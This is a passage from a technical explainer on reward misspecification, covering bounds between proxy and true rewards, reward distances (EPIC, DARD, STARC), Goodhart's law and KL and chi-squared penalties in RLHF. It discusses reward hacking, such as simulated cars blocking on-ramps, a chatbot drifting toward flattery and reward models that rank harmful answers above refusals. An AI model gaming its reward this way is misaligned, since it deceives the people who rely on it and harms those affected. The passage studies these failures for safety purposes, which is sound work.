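which is at least 4/9. The reward that accepts 2 and 3 describes the correct answers exactly in two thirds of the rounds, so it is wrong only 1/3 of the time. The gap of 1/9 never shrinks, because the demonstrations would look the same if answer 2 or 3 had the special role. If the learner also finds out after each round whether its own answer was correct, Pour and colleagues show that the average gap can shrink to zero.

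## What does closeness under a proxy reward guarantee about the true reward?

The guarantees for imitation and question answering hold for rewards in a known class. If we only have a proxy, the true reward may lie outside any class we could write down. We can still measure how close two policies are under the proxy, but how close they are under the true reward also depends on where the proxy is wrong and how differently the policies behave there.

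### How errors in the proxy carry over

Write r for the true reward, r̂ for the proxy and e = r − r̂ for the proxy's error. Value is the inner product of occupancy measure and reward, so for two policies with occupancy measures μ and μ',

J_r(π) − J_r(π') = Σ (μ − μ') · r̂ + Σ (μ − μ') · e.

Taking absolute values gives

d_r(π, π') ≤ d_r̂(π, π') + |Σ (μ − μ') · e|.

The second term is also a value distance, with the proxy's error as the reward. It is zero if the error is the same everywhere, because μ and μ' have the same total. It is also zero if μ and μ' are equal on every pair with an error, however large the errors are. Taylor's worry about imitators that ignore some aspects of behaviour applies to this term.

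Suppose the true reward in the four-answer example is 1 for either kind of correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −10 for a harmful one. The proxy scores harmful answers 0, so its error is −10 on them and 0 on everything else. π4 gives harmful answers 5% of the time, so its true value is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, while π1's is still 0.95.

| Distance from π1 | π2 | π3 | π4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the proxy | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
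| Under the true reward | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Bound: TV times the range of the true reward (11) | 9.35 | 4.95 | 0.55 |
| Bound: proxy distance plus TV times the range of the error (10) | 8.50 | 4.95 | 0.50 |

The proxy puts π4 at distance 0 from π1, but the true distance is 0.5. Total variation gives a valid upper bound of 0.55 without using the proxy. For π2, whose answers are just longer than π1's, the same method gives an upper bound of 9.35, although the true distance is 0.

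If we know only that the error is at most ε in absolute value, its range is at most 2ε. Since TV is at most 1, the true distance per step exceeds the proxy distance by at most 2ε. For total rewards, we multiply by the horizon, which gives 2εH, or 2ε/(1 − γ) with discounting. For example, two robots that both earn a proxy reward of 0.5 at every step might truly earn 0.51 and 0.49. With γ = 0.99, their true total rewards differ by 2, which equals the bound for ε = 0.01.

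The same bound applies to a policy π̂ that maximises the proxy. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward. Its proxy value is no higher than that of π̂, so the difference in proxy value cannot add to the regret, which is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Maximising the proxy is therefore safe if its error is small everywhere compared with what is at stake over the whole horizon.

### When two rewards agree about policies

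The size of the error can be a poor guide to how well a proxy ranks policies. If the true reward is 100 times the proxy, the error is large, but the proxy ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward multiplied by a tiny positive number is very close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Potential shaping can also create large errors in the proxy reward without altering any value distance. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', which shifts every policy's value by the same amount. For example, a designer can use it to reward a robot for each metre it moves towards a door, as well as for reaching it.

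More generally, two rewards give the same value distances up to scale exactly when they rank all policies in the same order or in opposite orders. The distances under a reward determine every policy's value up to an added constant and a possible change of sign, so rewards with proportional distances must rank policies in the same or opposite orders. Conversely, two rewards with the same order differ only by the three changes that Skalse and colleagues list, and of these only scaling affects distances. A useful distance between rewards should be zero when the orders match and large when they are opposite.

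One could instead train a policy on each reward and compare the results. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. An agent trained on either reward goes to A, so the test finds no difference. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the learned reward goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

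### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues compare the rewards directly with a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two steps. The first removes potential shaping by replacing r(s, a, s') with

r(s, a, s') + E[ γ · r(s', A, S') − r(s, A, S') − γ · r(S, A, S') ],

where S and S' are independent random states from one chosen distribution and A is a random action. To see that this works, suppose someone has shaped r with a potential Φ whose average is m. The four terms then change by

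- γΦ(s') − Φ(s),
- γ²m − γΦ(s'),
- −γm + Φ(s),
- −γ²m + γm,

which add up to zero. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It ignores positive scaling and runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition.

The four-answer example has nothing to shape, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If all four answers have equal weight, the correlation is 0.65 and the distance is 0.42. If we weight the answers by how often π1 gives them, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0, because π1 never gives the harmful answers on which the rewards differ.

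Coverage also enters the regret bound. By the decomposition, the regret per step is at most Σ |μ* − μ̂| · |e|, which is at most Σ (μ* + μ̂) · |e|. Suppose that at any step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. The regret per step is then at most 2K times the average error under the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues apply this to the standardised rewards, whose average difference is at most twice the EPIC distance. Converting back to the original reward costs a factor of up to 4‖r‖, where ‖r‖ is the root mean square reward under the coverage distribution. Altogether,

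regret ≤ 16 · K · ‖r‖ · EPIC(r, r̂) / (1 − γ).

K can reach 40,000 with 100 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage of all transitions. With ‖r‖ = 1 and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a regret below 1 would then require an EPIC distance below about 1.6 · 10⁻⁸.

In practice the distance is more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues had a simulated agent navigate around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by four methods and measured each reward's distance from the true one, with coverage from a random policy, an expert, or both. Then they trained new policies on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored them by the true reward. They also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distances misleading. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

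| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, expert coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
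| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance goes with a good return, even in the maze where none of them was learned. But under random or expert coverage, Mirage has a smaller distance than every learned reward, and a policy trained on it does about as badly as one trained on the worst of them. Only the mixed coverage reveals the problem, because it includes runs that get past the wall and then leave the expert's route.

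The two rewards learned from demonstrations are a similar case. The method trains a policy alongside each reward, and those policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the first policies made, but not on others.

### Impossible transitions

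EPIC is designed to ignore the environment's dynamics so that it can predict what happens if they change. But it requires a reward for every transition, including impossible ones, where a learned reward may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore proposes DARD, which uses an approximate model of the environment to remove shaping while staying close to the transitions the reward was trained on.

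Skalse and colleagues show that DARD can still depend on impossible transitions. In their example, three states form a ring, and either of two actions moves the agent to the next state. The two rewards being compared are both 0 for every possible move. For impossible moves, one reward gives 1 for the first action and the other gives 1 for the second. Every policy therefore earns 0 under both rewards, so the two rewards rank policies identically. Yet with uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, their EPIC distance is 0.87 and their DARD distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

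A large EPIC distance does not imply any regret. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could give a positive lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, all policies are equally good and regret is always zero.

Impossible transitions can also make EPIC too small. Two rewards might share huge values on impossible transitions and differ on every possible one. Their correlation is then close to 1, even though one reward's best policy may be the other's worst. The regret bound still holds because ‖r‖ is huge, but it doesn't limit the fraction of achievable reward that is lost. Skalse and colleagues argue for measuring regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies' values, and they prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way.

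### STARC

Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Computing one takes three steps:

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace each reward with a standard version, the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by how they depend on the next state.
2. **Normalise.** Divide by a measure of the standard reward's size, unless it is zero everywhere.
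3. **Measure.** Take an ordinary distance between the results, such as the Euclidean distance.

One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy π, for instance one that acts at random, and replace r(s, a, s') with the expected value of

r(s, a, S') + γV_π(S') − V_π(s),

where S' is the next state according to the real environment. This is the advantage A_π(s, a) from the performance difference lemma. The lemma writes every difference in value in terms of these advantages, so nothing that affects the comparison of policies gets lost. Impossible transitions drop out, and the two rewards on the ring are at distance 0.

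A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also bounds regret from both sides. Suppose we move from π_A to π_B and the proxy value does not fall. Then

J_r(π_A) − J_r(π_B) ≤ U · (max J_r − min J_r) · STARC(r, r̂),

where the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and U depends on the environment and the chosen distance but not on the rewards. For the lower bound, there is a constant L > 0 such that some move of this kind loses at least L · (max J_r − min J_r) · STARC(r, r̂).

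The upper bound applies directly to policies that are close under the proxy. If π and π' have equal proxy values, the bound applies in both directions, so their true values differ by at most U · (max J_r − min J_r) · STARC(r, r̂).

A geometric version of STARC makes the constants easier to understand. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) treats rewards as vectors, projects them onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ, and measures the angle θ between the projections. For a single question, occupancies are answer probabilities, which always add up to 1, so projecting means subtracting the average reward. In the four-answer example, the proxy becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the true reward becomes (3, 3, 2, −8). The angle between them is about 50°.

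Now let v be the change in occupancy when we move from π_A to π_B. If the proxy value doesn't fall, v is at most 90° from the proxy, so it is at most 90° + θ from the true reward. For θ up to 90°, the true value can then fall by at most the length of v times the length of r times sin θ. The length of v is at most the diameter of the set of occupancy measures. The gap between the best and worst true values is at least the length of r times the width of that set in its narrowest direction. Hence

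share of the achievable reward lost ≤ (diameter / width) · sin θ.

The lower bound comes from a small ball inside the set, where we can move in the worst direction. With four possible answers, diameter/width is 1.41, so an angle of 10° limits the loss to about 25%. At 50°, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. In the example, moving from always wrong to always harmful leaves the proxy value at 0 but loses 10 of the 11 points of true reward between the best and worst policies, or 91%.

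Any two distances that satisfy both bounds are within constant factors of each other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve substantially on STARC. But constant factors can matter a great deal, and the details of the distance did matter in their experiments. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of rewards, and computed how well each distance correlated with the regret from optimising the wrong reward.

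| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with advantages, Euclidean distance | 0.856 |
| STARC with advantages, sum of absolute differences | 0.873 |

When they kept EPIC's first step but used the largest difference instead of the Euclidean distance, the correlation fell to 0.052.

They also tested a simulated robot arm, where they had to estimate the distance from samples. The true reward and a shaped copy of it are at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. It was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The estimates rank the rewards correctly, but noise inflates the small distances, much as it does when we estimate TV from observed frequencies.

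In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) object that STARC with advantages requires a value function. Computing one can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances are meant to avoid. EPIC and DARD take less computation but need rewards for most transitions. On a 10 × 10 grid, for example, there are at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Their distance, SRRD, adds further averages to EPIC's first step to cope with missing transitions. In tests that ranged from gridworlds to the game StarCraft II, SRRD was better than the earlier distances at recognising rewards inferred from the same agent.

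### Low training error is not enough

A developer who learns a reward from data usually knows only its average error on that kind of data. In a post about *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri explains why a low average error can be compatible with the worst possible policy. Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues call this problem error-regret mismatch.

In the example with four answers, suppose one in 10,000 answers in the training data is harmful. The learned reward is correct for the other three kinds but gives harmful answers 1.1 instead of −10. Its error on harmful answers is 11.1, so its average error is 0.0011, about 0.01% of the true reward's range. But 1.1 is now the highest score available, so the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives harmful answers, and its true value is −10.

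The construction works whenever some bad policy stays within a small part of the data. The learned reward can be badly wrong there and right everywhere else, and the average error hardly changes. To rule this out, the error must be small even in comparison with the rarest case. Let ε be the average error as a fraction of the reward's range, and D_min the smallest probability that the data distribution gives to any state-action pair. Fluri and colleagues prove that regret stays below a fraction L of the achievable reward if

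ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J_r / range of r) · D_min · L,

and that this threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. Here J_r is the discounted total, so (1 − γ) times its range is never more than the range of r, and the threshold is at most D_min · L/√2. If there are 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens, at least one has a probability of 10^−94 or less. Keeping regret below 10% would then require an average error below 10^−95, which no finite amount of testing could establish.

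Choosing better training data doesn't always help. Fluri and colleagues imagine a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb but could explain it in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 1,000 such styles, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, whatever data we collect. A reward model with an average error of 0.1% of the range could therefore prefer that style to a refusal. They prove that if enough bad policies behave in completely different ways, every data distribution is unsafe in this sense. They also find unsafe cases when training includes a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference.

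These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to find it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. Mirage is similar, since its designers built it to fail. For small problems, Fluri and colleagues derive linear inequalities that determine exactly which data distributions are safe, but writing them down requires knowing the true reward.

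### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Optimising a proxy often increases the true reward at first and decreases it later. This is one form of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues explain this pattern using the geometry of occupancy measures.

Suppose a chatbot can give flattering, plain or rude answers. The proxy reward is the user rating, which is 1, 0.8 and 0 respectively. The true reward is usefulness, which is 0.4, 1 and 0. The angle between the two rewards is about 47°. The chatbot starts by giving each kind of answer a third of the time, and training moves these probabilities in the direction that raises the rating fastest.

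| | Flattering | Plain | Rude | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Rude answers disappear | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At first, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy. Because this direction is less than 90° from the true reward, usefulness must rise too. Training can no longer move in this direction once the probability of rude answers reaches zero, which is a boundary of the set of possible policies. It can then raise the rating only by moving along the boundary, replacing plain answers with flattering ones, which lowers usefulness.

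With many states, the path turns at each boundary it meets, and each turn may lead it in a direction that lowers the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks with every turn, so the path becomes less aligned with the proxy. This is why the risk of lowering the true reward grows with more optimisation. A smaller angle between the rewards reduces this risk, because the path has to turn further before it starts to lower the true reward.

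They looked for this pattern in gridworlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies that mixed the true reward with a second random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, out of 30,400 data points. The effect therefore doesn't need a specially designed proxy. But real proxies aren't random mixtures, so the 19.3% doesn't measure how common the effect is in practice.

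### When to stop

Suppose we know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A change v in occupancy is sure to raise the true value, whichever reward within that angle is the true one, if v is less than 90° − θ from the proxy. Since the cosine of 90° − θ is sin θ, this gives a test that uses only the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues stop training as soon as the next step would satisfy

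(gain in proxy value) / (length of v) < sin θ · (length of the projected proxy).

For the chatbot, the ratio of the left side to the length of the projected proxy is 1 on the first stretch and 0.19 on the second. The rule therefore stops at the boundary if θ is above about 11°, and the actual θ is 47°. The true value at the boundary is 0.67, the highest on the path.

The rule can also block changes that would have helped. In the four-answer example, going from π3 to π1 replaces wrong answers with correct ones and raises the true value by 0.45. The rule rejects this change because its ratio, 0.71, is below sin 50°, which is about 0.76. The rule has to protect against every reward 50° from the proxy, and at least one of them would make the same change harmful.

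In the experiments, stopping by this rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. They also give an objective whose solution is the policy that does best in the worst case over all rewards within angle θ of the proxy. The objective is the proxy value minus a penalty, proportional to tan θ, on the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy.

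These guarantees all depend on knowing θ. In the comments on the blog version of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation. In a classic story, the British offered a reward for dead snakes, and people began to farm snakes. Dead snakes were a good proxy until the farming began, after which they were not even approximately right. A bound on the angle assumes from the start that this kind of breakdown is limited.

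Another commenter questioned the angle's equal weighting of every state-action pair. Two rewards could be at a small angle because they agree on a vast number of improbable situations, even if they disagree on the few that actually arise. One of the researchers replied that the uniform weighting follows from the mathematics and measures whether the proxy agrees with the true reward across most situations, including ones that current policies rarely reach. The researcher conceded that a uniform distribution is probably far from any seen in practice. The weighting also means that two rewards can look close on ordinary behaviour and still be at a large angle, as in the snakes example.

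The reply addresses Wentworth's example better than it addresses the objection about weighting. In the snake bounty example, the angle was large all along, and a correct bound on it would have stopped the policy early. But ordinary behaviour doesn't provide such a bound, for the same reason that low training error doesn't bound regret. On weighting, a small angle θ still limits the loss to (diameter/width) · sin θ. But if some situations are rare under every policy, the set of occupancy measures is very thin in those directions, so its width is tiny and even a small angle may guarantee almost nothing.

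## Which limit on departure from a trusted policy protects against a wrong proxy?

Staying close to a reference policy offers some protection even when nobody knows where the proxy is wrong. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, so a policy that stays close enough to ordinary driving will rarely do so either, whatever its proxy reward. The amount of protection depends on how we measure closeness and on what we know about the proxy's errors when it scores the reference policy's behaviour.

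### Limiting the probability ratio

Let p be the probability that the new policy gives to an answer and q the probability under the reference policy. Suppose that p/q never exceeds a number M. Let c be a hidden cost, the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward, and assume that it is never negative. Then

E_P[c] = Σ p · c ≤ M · Σ q · c = M · E_Q[c].

If a new policy is at most M times as likely as the reference policy to give any particular answer, its expected hidden cost is at most M times the reference policy's. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the policy with the highest expected proxy reward under this limit. It ranks the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them. For M = 10, we can approximate it by drawing 1,000 answers from the reference policy and choosing at random among the best 100.

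Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One answer in 20,000 does 100 points of harm that the proxy does not measure, so the reference policy's expected unmeasured harm is 0.005 points.

| M | Proxy value | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.500 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 0.05 | 0.900 |
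| 100 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The guarantee is best at M = 10. Raising M further adds little proxy reward, while the possible loss keeps growing in proportion to M.

A policy's guarantee against hidden costs depends only on the largest factor by which it raises any answer's probability above the reference policy's, because all the cost might fall on that answer. A policy that only maximises the proxy puts all its probability on one answer. If that answer has probability one in a million under the reference policy, the expected hidden cost can be a million times the reference policy's.

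The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the assumption that c is never negative. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers do hidden harm of 100 and another 1% do hidden good of 100. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer with M = 10 might give the harmful answers ten times as often and never give the beneficial ones, for an average loss of 10. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions and we know only their average, only exact imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee.

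### From the largest ratio to KL

Taylor also described a family of limits that runs from KL to the largest ratio. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_P[ (p/q)^(α − 1) ].

The Rényi divergence of order α from the trusted policy becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1 and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the trusted policy's. If we maximise the proxy value minus γ times this divergence, order 1 gives a policy with probabilities proportional to q · e^{r̂/γ}, where q is the trusted policy's probability and r̂ is the proxy reward. Infinite order gives a quantilizer.

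These limits differ greatly in how common they allow a rare harm to become. The quantilizer with M = 10 has a largest ratio of 10, a chi-squared of 9, a KL of 2.30 and a TV of 0.9. Suppose one in 20,000 of the reference policy's answers is harmful, and we know only one of these four numbers. For each number, the table gives the largest share of the new policy's answers that could be harmful.

| What we know | Largest possible share of harmful answers |
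|---|---|
| Largest ratio is 10 | 0.05% |
| Chi-squared is 9 | 2.1% |
| KL is 2.30 | 29% |
| TV is 0.9 | 90% |

Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives the pattern for any order above 1. With b = α/(α − 1),

E_P[c] ≤ e^{D_α(P‖Q)/b} · ( E_Q[c^b] )^{1/b}.

For the largest ratio, b is 1 and we need only the average cost under the reference policy. For chi-squared, b is 2 and we need the mean squared cost. As the order falls towards 1, b grows without limit, and the bound depends more and more on the largest costs, even if they are rare.

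### Where KL works and where it fails

KL is nevertheless the usual choice for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of answers, then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model.

This gives a real guarantee if the proxy's error has light tails. When the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the reference policy, the Donsker–Varadhan bound implies

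gain in true value ≥ gain in proxy value − σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 0.1 and a KL of 10 nats, the true gain is at most 0.45 smaller than the proxy gain.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that KL gives no such protection when the tails are heavy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^{−ax} for every a > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have a proxy value as high as we like and a KL as close to zero as we like. We can construct one as follows:

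1. Choose a high threshold t, and let G(t) be the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above t.
2. Scale up the probabilities of all those answers by the same factor until they total b/t, for some fixed b. Scale down the rest to compensate.
3. The proxy value rises by about b or more, because a probability of about b/t has moved to scores above t.
4. The KL is at most (b/t) · ln(1/G(t)). With heavy tails, ln(1/G(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t rises.

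For example, let the proxy score exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x ≥ 1, and take b = 10.

| | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above t, reference policy | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Probability above t, new policy | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Gain in proxy value | 15 | 15 |
| KL divergence | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

The second policy is very close to the reference in KL divergence, but much farther from it than the first policy is in chi-squared divergence. This reward has a variance of 0.75, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz bound any policy that gains 15 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300.

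If the true reward is light-tailed, the true value hardly moves when KL is this small, even if the proxy value rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy here is no worse than the one it started from. A heavy-tailed hidden cost is more dangerous, because the same construction can make its expected value arbitrarily large with almost no KL.

Other limits can also leave us with no true gain. Suppose the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, whose own tail is sufficiently lighter. Kwa and colleagues show, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, that if we keep only answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, their average true reward returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer selects answers this way, so its gain in true reward would vanish as M grows, while the possible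 hidden cost would keep rising.

A KL penalty works better when the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. With penalty coefficient β, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the trusted policy by e^{r̂/β}, up to a constant. If the proxy r̂ is the true reward r plus an error x, this factor is e^{r/β} · e^{x/β}. By independence, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward, so the policy's true value is the same as if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues prove that this value grows without limit as β falls to zero, if the true reward has no upper bound.

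A proxy can fail even if it is right on average for answers of every true quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy has normal noise with standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is exact otherwise. Extremely high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive noise, so selecting them gains nothing in the limit.

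Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. The result for random strings of tokens was less clear. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. Llama gives the best one a probability of about e^{−1340}, so a policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and it would gain only about 0.026 in reward. In the heavy-tailed construction, by contrast, a tiny KL divergence allows a large gain.

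The search covered only a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible texts, so it could have missed a heavy tail. Even if the tails are light, a KL penalty may not be enough, because the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. In earlier experiments, Gao and colleagues found that true quality falls when training pushes a reward model's score too far. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence between error and quality explains this, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

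### Chi-squared and correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues call r̂ a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, for example, the automated cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

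Their bound follows from splitting the proxy into two parts. Standardise both rewards, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and call the results ẑ and z. Then

ẑ = ρ · z + w,

where the remainder w has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with z. Now average both sides under the new policy. The left side becomes the gain in proxy value and the average of z becomes the gain in true value, both in standard deviations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the average of w is at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's. Rearranging gives

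true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ) / ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the square root is 0.6, so the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If chi-squared exceeds about 2.8, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true improvement.

The bound isn't tight, and in this example the true gain is exactly 0.8. A chi-squared of 1 allows a proxy gain of at most one standard deviation, and a policy can reach it only if p/q − 1 equals ẑ everywhere, which makes the true gain equal to ρ. Splitting the true reward instead of the proxy gives a sharper bound:

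true gain ≥ ρ · (proxy gain) − √( (1 − ρ²) · (χ² − (proxy gain)²) ).

Both bounds are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so they give the same test for whether the true value has risen. Karwowski and colleagues use this test for early stopping, with ρ as the cosine of the angle between the rewards, except that the version here weights each state-action pair by how often the reference policy visits it.

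Because of this weighting, ρ can be measured by labelling a sample of the reference policy's behaviour with the true reward and computing its correlation with the proxy. But the sample may miss rare harm. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 in ordinary behaviour, where the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, and one answer in 10,000 does harm that lowers the true reward by 1,000 and is unrelated to the proxy. The correlation over all behaviour is then about 0.08. To guarantee an improvement, the proxy gain has to reach 99.7% of the maximum that the chi-squared limit allows, instead of the 60% that a correlation of 0.8 would require. A sample of 2,000 labelled answers has an 82% chance of containing no harmful answer.

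A high correlation can also come from things the policy doesn't control. For any correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. In their example for correlations of at most 0.5, much of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state. Similarly, easy questions might score well under both rewards, while the proxy gives higher scores to worse answers to the same question. Subtracting each question's average reward before computing the correlation would remove this effect.

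### Limits on actions and limits on occupancies

The mountain path shows why this bound compares occupancy measures instead of actions. Suppose the reference policy steps off the path with probability 0.001 at each time step, and the new policy does so with probability 0.01. The chi-squared divergence between their actions is 0.08 in each state on the path. But with γ = 0.99, the new policy spends 50% of its discounted time at the bottom of the cliff and the reference policy spends 9%, so the chi-squared divergence between their occupancy measures is about 2.0.

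Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference, so its actions stayed close to the reference's, but the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that almost no limit on action distributions can give a general lower bound on the true gain. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two kinds of limit are the same.

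The researchers estimate the ratio of two policies' occupancies by training a second network to tell the policies' state-action pairs apart. They tested the penalties in five environments. For RLHF, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Gridworld |
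|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state-action occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, state-action occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
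| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

All of the penalties avoid the disastrous results in the second row. Switching from actions to occupancies matters most for glucose, where the action penalties did no better than the reference policy. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is mostly smaller. In RLHF it is 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between runs with KL. With penalties on states alone, KL did slightly better than chi-squared in the pandemic simulator, at −10.24 against −10.68.

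These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers could find because they knew the true reward. A developer with only the proxy would have to choose the strength in advance. The theory suggests multiplying the square root of chi-squared by √(1 − ρ²) times the proxy's standard deviation. Chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which matters more to such a developer than the best result.

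### Chi-squared with preference data

A proxy can also be wrong because its designers had too little data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The data are pairs of answers from the reference policy, each pair labeled with the better answer. The paper assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer a beats answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^{r(b) − r(a)}).

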